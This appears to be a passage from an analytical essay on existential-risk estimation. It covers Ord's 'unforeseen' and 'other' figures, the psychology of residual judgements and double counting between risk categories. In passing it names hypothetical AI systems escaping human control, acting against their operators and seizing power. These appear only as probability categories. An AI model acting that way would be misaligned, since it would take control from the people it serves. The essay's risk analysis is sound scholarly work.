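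The second outcome seems more likely, at least at first, because AI can speed up theory and design before it speeds up factories, treaties or the spread of medicines. Acceleration would therefore probably raise the residual for this century, mostly by bringing later risks forward, but also by giving people less time to deal with each new danger. The 6.2 percent calculated above is a reasonable illustration of one compressed decade for someone who accepts Ord's figure and thinks he made no allowance for faster research. The 29 percent is much harder to defend, because it requires a century of continuous acceleration in which neither AI nor anything else makes discoveries safer.

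## How well people judge "everything else"

The 6.2 percent estimate for a century with one compressed decade starts from Ord's judgement of how much danger lies outside his list. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, using topics much more familiar than human extinction. They found that people's estimates for "everything else" depend heavily on the rest of the list.

### A car that won't start

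Engineers use a *fault tree* to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full version had seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Most branches listed more specific causes.

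One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree. They imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. Cars still fail to start for those reasons, so the second group should have counted those cases under "all other problems". To use invented numbers, if the first group gave 40 of the 100 cases to the three branches and 5 to "all other problems", a second group with the same beliefs should give "all other problems" 45.

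Both the mechanics and the college students moved far too few cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", and assigned the rest to the branches they could still see. The mechanics had surely met the missing faults at work, so their mistake didn't come from ignorance. Apparently, people can know about a danger and still fail to allow for it under "other".

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people assigned more of the cases to a branch of the tree when it was split into two, while adding detail had only small effects.

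Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the low estimates. They varied how believable the story behind the tree was and separately watched people think up causes.

- *Availability*: people judge by what comes to mind, and a cause that isn't on the page may not.
- *Ambiguity*: people may be unsure where a cause belongs. Without a branch for the starting system, someone might count a broken starter motor as a battery problem.
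- *Credibility*: people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

The reason people give "other" a low figure matters for existential risk assessments. If they reclassify the missing causes under listed ones, the low figure needn't be a mistake. An assessor could reasonably count mirror bacteria under engineered pandemics, for example. Misplaced trust in a list would mainly affect people reading someone else's. Availability would also affect the people who write the lists. Searching harder for unlisted dangers could reduce that problem, but only for dangers that someone has already described.

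Another limitation of the car experiment is that it compared the groups only with each other, not with a garage's repair records. Their answers conflicted, so at least one group was wrong, but it might have been the group shown the full tree, if seeing faults listed led people to exaggerate them.

### How descriptions change probabilities

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. When someone compares description A with description B, the judged probability of A is

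P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Spelling out the parts of A, which psychologists call *unpacking*, tends to raise s(A) even if the meaning stays the same. Unpacking A therefore tends to raise the judged probability of A, while unpacking B tends to lower it.

If "some other cause" has a support of 1 and the named causes of extinction have a support of 9, the residual gets 10 percent of the probability. If a survey replaced "some other cause" with "nanotechnology, climate change, or a danger nobody has described", and this doubled the residual's support, its share would rise to 2/11, or 18 percent. If the survey instead kept the original phrase but described five ways that AI could kill everyone, and this raised the support for the named causes to 12, the residual's share would fall to 1/13, or 8 percent.

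When people choose between only two possibilities, their probabilities usually add up to 100 percent. When they judge several possibilities one at a time, the total tends to exceed 100 percent. The excess is larger when people estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies. This is a reason to ask how many cases out of 100 have a particular cause, although the mechanics made their mistake even when asked this way.

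The excess also grows when the same evidence fits several possibilities. For example, news of rapid progress in AI fits a takeover by AI systems, misuse by a dictator and a war fought with AI weapons. Someone who estimates each one's share of AI catastrophes separately might raise all three estimates, even though the shares of a fixed total can't all rise.

If people overestimate named causes when they judge them one by one, subtracting those estimates from a total leaves too little for everything else. The superforecasters' implied residual of about 0.5 percent may therefore be too low, unless they also overestimated the total.

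### The pull towards equal shares

People who divide 100 percent among several options often stay too close to equal shares. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how someone has partitioned the possibilities. A simple model is

reported share = w/n + (1 − w)s

where *n* is the number of options, *s* is the share a person would give after careful thought, and *w* is the strength of the pull towards equal shares.

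Take an assessor who, on reflection, would attribute 80 percent of existential risk to AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and 20 percent to everything else. If *w* is a half, the way the list is cut has these effects:

| Rows on the list | Number of rows | Reported share for everything else |
|---|---|---|
| The named risks in one row, everything else in another | 2 | 35% |
| One row for each named risk, one for everything else | 4 | 22.5% |
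| The named risks in nine rows, one for everything else | 10 | 15% |
| One row for each named risk, five for everything else | 8 | 41% |

If the total risk is 10 percent and the assessor's considered view of the residual is 2 percentage points, the reported residual would range from 1.5 to 4.1 points. The pull of one half is an invented figure, and a weaker pull would distort the answers less. With *w* at 0.2, the residual would be 18 percent of the total risk on the ten-row list and 26 percent on the two-row list.

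Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2020 survey of AI researchers may show this pull. An equal share among its six options was about 17 percent, and each of the three takeover scenarios averaged close to that. But averages also even out when people disagree as strongly as these respondents did. "Other scenarios" got more than an equal share, so the researchers don't seem to have neglected that option as the mechanics did. Giving half the researchers a shorter list would have shown how much the number of options mattered.

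### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The format in which people answer can affect their estimates even more than the list does. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, as titotal recounts. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both were between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

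The institute then asked the same group again, but first gave them about ten examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which were 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than before.

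In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said people often don't know the difference between a number like 2 percent and one like 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said she was an optimist and suggested about 15 percent.

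Karger also described a follow-up in which the institute removed the lowest examples. Several people then chose the lowest number still on the page. He wasn't sure how to interpret these answers. The people might have had a poor sense of small probabilities, or only meant that the risk was very low.

titotal thinks the best explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency for an uncertain estimate to stay near whatever number a person has just seen or thought of. Odds like "1 in X" make people think of lotteries, and the examples add to the effect. Percentages may push the other way, because people rarely use them for anything below 1 percent. As titotal points out, at least one set of answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and both could be.

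The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. Researchers could separate the two by giving the same examples as percentages, with 0.0003 percent for lightning, or by asking for odds alongside examples of common events, such as rolling a five. If the estimates stayed tiny with percentages, the examples would be the more likely cause.

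Examples can also improve a guess. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the roughly 1 in 50,000 that Karger remembered from the data. But there is no comparable data on extinction, so nobody can tell whether the examples made the extinction estimates better or worse.

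At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't repeated the test with superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be less sensitive to the format, since many experts already had an opinion and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities. Even a small effect could matter, though. If a format halved the superforecasters' total without changing their other answers, it would remove nearly all of their implied residual.

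Karger advises anyone using such forecasts in a model to allow for more uncertainty. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute listed five topics for further research, including better ways of asking about low probabilities.

### How often "none of the above" comes true

Real forecasts could show whether people give enough probability to unlisted outcomes. Some forecasting questions offer a few named answers and "none of the above", for example when an election has several likely candidates but an outsider could still enter. No tournament seems to have published a comparison of the probability forecasters gave that option with how often it was correct.

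If forecasters gave "none of the above" an average probability of 8 percent on 200 unrelated questions, it should be the right answer about 16 times. Chance would usually keep the count between 8 and 24, so 20 would mean little, but 30 would suggest that their estimates were far too low.

The result would also depend on how thorough the question writer was, because "none of the above" is correct less often when the options include every likely answer. A better tournament would give some forecasters a long list of options and others a short one for the same question. If those with the short list moved too little probability to "none of the above", the car result would apply even to people who lose points for mistakes.

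Engineers' predictions are the closest substitute. Reactor cores melted about four times as often as the 1975 safety study had predicted, partly because of accidents it had left out. But this is weak evidence about how well people judge a deliberate allowance for unlisted risks, because the study's estimate didn't include one.

### Ord's rows and surveys without them

Ord wrote his own list, whereas the mechanics saw a list that somebody else had shortened. He also thought about what scientists in 1930 would have missed, which should have made it easier to keep omissions in mind. He was therefore probably less likely to neglect the residual than someone reading his table without its two residual rows, who would be in much the same position as the mechanics with the short tree. This is a good reason to print a row for unforeseen risks even if its estimate is poor.

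Other features of the table could have made Ord's estimate for everything else too high. He gave it two rows, "unforeseen" and "other", but gave AI only one. He might have given a single row less than the two rows' combined 5.3 percent, and less still if AI takeover, misuse and gradual loss of control had each had a separate row. The format is a less likely source of error, because Ord used odds throughout and went as low as one in a billion for stellar explosions. But he could also have anchored on his larger estimates. He gave unforeseen risks the same 1 in 30 as engineered pandemics.

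Nobody has measured how strongly these effects influence someone who has spent years on the subject, and they bias estimates in different directions. They don't justify raising or lowering the 1 in 30, but they are another reason to think that a range of a factor of 3 either way is too narrow.

Readers can also misjudge Ord's table. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, because people may take the bigger number for the bigger risk. A reader could think that "other" risks, at 1 in 50, are more likely than unforeseen ones, at 1 in 30. A common denominator avoids this. Ord's figures imply about 333 catastrophes from unforeseen risks, 200 from "other" risks and 10 from nuclear war in 10,000 centuries like this one.

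When a survey has no residual row, as in the tournament, a forecaster who reaches a total by thinking through the listed causes could easily forget the rest, which would make the implied residual too low.

Organisers who add "some other cause" to a future survey could show different versions of the list to randomly chosen groups. If estimates for "some other cause" varied a lot between versions, they could publish the range. They could also ask respondents to write down a few missing dangers before making that estimate. This should help respondents remember what the list leaves out, but support theory predicts that it would also raise their estimates, possibly by too much.

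## Whether the same risk is counted twice

An estimate for "everything else" depends on which risks the other estimates cover. If Ord's 1 in 10 for AI and his 1 in 30 for unforeseen risks both include a weapon invented by an AI system, his total counts that danger twice. If neither includes it, the total is too low.

### Where Ord's rows meet

Ord's "other" row, which he puts at 1 in 50, covers five kinds of danger, from dystopias to radical scientific experiments. These average 0.4 percent, four times his estimate for nuclear war. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird inferred that Ord must consider at least some of them much riskier than nuclear war, and suggested dystopias and nanotechnology as candidates.

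Dystopias are hard to separate from the rest of the table because a dystopia is an outcome, while most of the other rows are causes. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI system that took control might not want to kill everyone, since humans could be the most interesting thing it had access to. People would then live under its control with no say in their future, which would be both an AI catastrophe and a permanent dystopia.

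The limits of the AI row are also unclear. Aird lists five kinds of catastrophe that "unaligned artificial intelligence" might include:

- AI systems that aren't trying to do what their operators want, such as one that plans to seize power
- AI systems that try to do what their operators want but make catastrophic mistakes
- AI systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI systems that follow the values people think they hold, when those values turn out to be wrong
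- AI systems that cause danger as a side effect of their normal use, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord's book concentrates on the first of the five kinds but also mentions others, and Aird saw three ways to read the 1 in 10 estimate. It might cover all five kinds, leave some out because Ord thinks they are negligible, or leave out some that are serious. On the second reading, the omitted risks would have to be tiny, because the table has a row for stellar explosions at one in a billion.

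Ord's explanation of the estimate partly clarifies which risks it covers, because he bases it on the chance that humanity loses control of its future. That includes losing control to machines, whether suddenly or gradually. A dictator with obedient AI systems is harder to classify, because a human would still be in charge but humanity as a whole would not.

### Whether the named rows leave anything out

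Some people suspect that the other rows already cover most of the 1 in 30. When Wiblin raised this with Ord and asked what was left, Koehler jokingly suggested "killer philosophy", which would arguably also fit under dystopian scenarios. Environmental damage covers the side effects of industry, and radical experiments cover most accidents physicists might cause.

Stefan Schubert made a similar point in a July 2020 comment on Michael Dickens's *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, a post arguing that undiscovered risks may be worse than known ones. Schubert thought Ord's categories might be broad enough to leave few truly unknown risks. If so, a danger discovered in 2060 would probably fall into a category Ord had already estimated in 2020, and his separate estimate for unforeseen risks would count its probability a second time.

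Schubert also pointed out that there could still be undiscovered dangers within a category, such as a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe. A category can include such a danger even if its probability estimate doesn't. Suppose a list from 1930 had a row for war. Atomic bombs would have belonged there, though Aird notes that one can treat nuclear weapons either as something new or as part of a long trend in weaponry. An assessor thinking of artillery and poison gas, however, would have given war almost no chance of ending humanity. Nuclear winter later raised the same problem for estimates of nuclear war based only on blast and fallout. An assessor has to include the probability of an unknown mechanism in either the row for its category or the residual.

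Whether Ord counts a danger twice depends on how he reached each figure. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war already allows for the possibility of another overlooked effect like nuclear winter, so his estimate for unforeseen risks shouldn't include one. His AI estimate starts from the general chance of losing control, so it includes methods of takeover that nobody has thought of.

His reasoning about engineered pandemics is narrower. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the risk is high mainly because someone might try to make a disease that kills as many people as possible. He saw less risk in accidents during research that makes existing diseases more dangerous, partly because the altered germs would still be fairly similar to wild ones. Mirror bacteria would be very different from wild ones, and scientists might make them without meaning harm. They fit under the heading "engineered pandemics",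 but his reasoning doesn't cover them, so in 2020 at least part of their risk probably belonged in the residual.

### How one risk gets into two rows

Overlapping definitions are the simplest cause of double counting, as with dystopias and AI. But an assessor can count a risk twice even when every row is clearly defined, because a single catastrophe can have several causes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which maps how AI could lead to disaster, defines a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination".

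Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a government fighting a great-power war will use AI to design a pathogen that ends civilisation, and that removing the war, the AI or the pathogen would eliminate the whole risk. An assessor who asks how much risk each cause is responsible for will get 1 percent three times, and adding the answers would give a total of 3 percent when the actual risk is 1 percent.

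Ord thinks great-power war effectively contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, but his table has no row for it, and the row for nuclear war is only 0.1 percent. *A critique of The Precipice* praises Ord for distinguishing direct threats from *risk factors*, which make a catastrophe more likely without being direct threats. If the table is complete, most of the contribution from great-power war must already be in other rows, such as AI and engineered pandemics, so giving war its own row would count that contribution twice.

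The formula for combining independent risks doesn't correct this double counting. It adjusts for the chance that two separate catastrophes both occur, but it still treats two rows that describe the same catastrophe as separate risks.

An assessor can also count doubt about a model twice. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment is almost perfectly safe, but an assessor follows the advice of Ord and colleagues and gives it a 0.1 percent risk in case the physicists' theory is wrong. If the assessor then adds 0.1 percent to unforeseen risks because the experiment might do something nobody predicted, the total includes the same doubt twice. Doubt about how dangerous a listed risk is belongs in that risk's row, because the unforeseen category is for dangers missing from the list.

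Evidence about the total risk can also change the estimates for particular risks, as Pablo Stafforini, another commenter on Dickens's post, noted. One example is the Fermi paradox. AI takeover is a poor explanation for why we see no aliens, presumably because the AI systems could spread through the galaxy themselves. Someone who accepts this evidence should therefore move probability from AI to other dangers. Raising the residual while leaving the AI row unchanged would make the total too high.

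### Risks that fall between rows

Narrow definitions can leave out some risks. In 2004, for example, the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. A pandemic caused by an unaltered virus escaping from a laboratory would be neither "naturally" arising nor engineered, so it has no obvious place in Ord's table. This risk is probably small, because an ordinary virus is unlikely to end humanity.

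The gap around AI could be much larger. Aird tentatively thought that none of the first four kinds of AI catastrophe on his list was more important than the other three combined. If he is right, and Ord's 10 percent covers only the first kind, the other three add up to at least another 10 percent.

If half of the 1 in 30 is already in other rows, the unforeseen row should be 1 in 60. The other rows leave an 85 percent chance of escaping catastrophe, so the total becomes

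1 − (0.85 × 59/60) = 16.4%

The table compares this with other possible corrections, again treating the risks as independent.

| Correction to Ord's table | Total existential risk |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| Half of "unforeseen" is already in other rows | 16.4% |
| Half of "unforeseen" and half of "other" are already in other rows | 15.6% |
| All of "unforeseen" and all of "other" are already in other rows | 13.3% |
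| The AI row leaves out routes worth another 10% | 26.1% |

Removing every possible overlap in the two residual rows lowers the total by 4.5 percentage points, while filling the gap in the AI row raises it by more than 8 points. Some of the missing AI routes may already be in the residual rows, but even if those rows contained only missing AI routes, the total would be about 22 percent. Asking Ord what his AI figure covers would therefore be more useful than measuring the overlap exactly.

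The overlap with each row also can't be larger than that row's own estimate. If half of the 1 in 30 were counted twice, the overlap would be about 1.7 percentage points. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage total only 0.3 points, so most of that overlap would have to be with AI, engineered pandemics or "other". With James Fodor's far lower figures for AI and engineered pandemics, all the rows except "other" and "unforeseen" total less than 0.4 percent, so a sceptic who accepts those figures can't dismiss most of the 1 in 30 as a repeat of the AI and pandemic rows.

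### Rules that keep the rows apart

An assessor can avoid most double counting by assigning each catastrophe to its *first cause*, the earliest event that has a row in the table and without which the catastrophe would not have happened. Each row still needs a clear definition. In the examples below, the AI row covers systems that make catastrophic mistakes or act against their operators' wishes, but not people's deliberate misuse of obedient systems.

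| Catastrophe | Rows it might fit | Row under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes human control and releases a pathogen | AI, engineered pandemics | AI |
| An AI system seizes power with a weapon nobody had imagined | AI, unforeseen | AI |
| An AI warning system makes a mistake that starts a nuclear war | AI, nuclear war | AI |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule permanently | AI, other | Other |
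| A state at war releases an engineered pathogen | Engineered pandemics | Engineered pandemics |
| Chemists use AI to invent a product with an unknown, deadly side effect | AI, unforeseen | Unforeseen |

Without the limit on the AI row, the last case would go there too. As AI takes on more research, that row could then come to include nearly every danger from new technology.

Assigning each catastrophe to its last cause, the thing that finally kills people or ends their freedom, would also prevent double counting. However, it would split AI takeovers among the rows for whatever weapons the AI systems used, including unforeseen ones. Using the same rule throughout matters more than which rule the assessor chooses. Neither rule determines the probability assigned to a row, so an assessor who moves AI-enabled dictatorship into "other" must also check whether 1 in 50 is still high enough.

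The list also needs a fixed date, because a danger that was unforeseen when the author made the estimate may look like a named risk to a later reader, who could count it under both headings. Publishing the dangers the author had in mind for each row would also help. For example, the idea of mirror bacteria was already in print in 2020, but if Ord hadn't come across it, none of his estimates for specific dangers could have taken it into account.

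When someone names a new danger, the assessor should move probability out of the residual instead of just adding a row. Suppose Ord's 1 in 30 stands for six unforeseen dangers with a risk of about 0.56 percent each. Naming one of them should take 0.56 percent out of the unforeseen row. The new row then gets whatever estimate the evidence supports:

| Estimate for the newly named danger | Total if probability moves out of the residual | Total if the assessor only adds a row |
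|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17.5% | 17.9% |
| 0.56% | 17.8% | 18.3% |
| 3% | 19.9% | 20.3% |

With the first method, the total changes only if the danger turns out to be more or less serious than expected. The difference between the methods is small for one danger but grows with each one added. If people named all six and each had the expected risk, adding rows without reducing the residual would raise the total to 20.6 percent, although nobody had learned anything to justify the increase.

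When a newly identified risk is listed separately, its probability should come out of whichever rows originally included it. The probability of a newly discovered way for AI to seize power should usually come out of the existing AI row. For mirror bacteria, some of the probability might come from engineered pandemics and some from the residual.

Subtracting an equal share from the estimate for unforeseen risks each time a new danger is named may also subtract too much. A commenter on Aird's post argued that people are likely to notice dangers that first cause smaller disasters, so the dangers still unforeseen are more likely to strike at full scale without warning. Aird partly agreed, but thought the most worrying unknown risks would come from new technologies, which haven't yet had a chance to cause small disasters.

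The residual also doesn't have to shrink towards zero as people name more dangers. A new hundred-year estimate made in 2050 will need a new allowance, because it will cover 30 years of possible inventions that Ord's did not.
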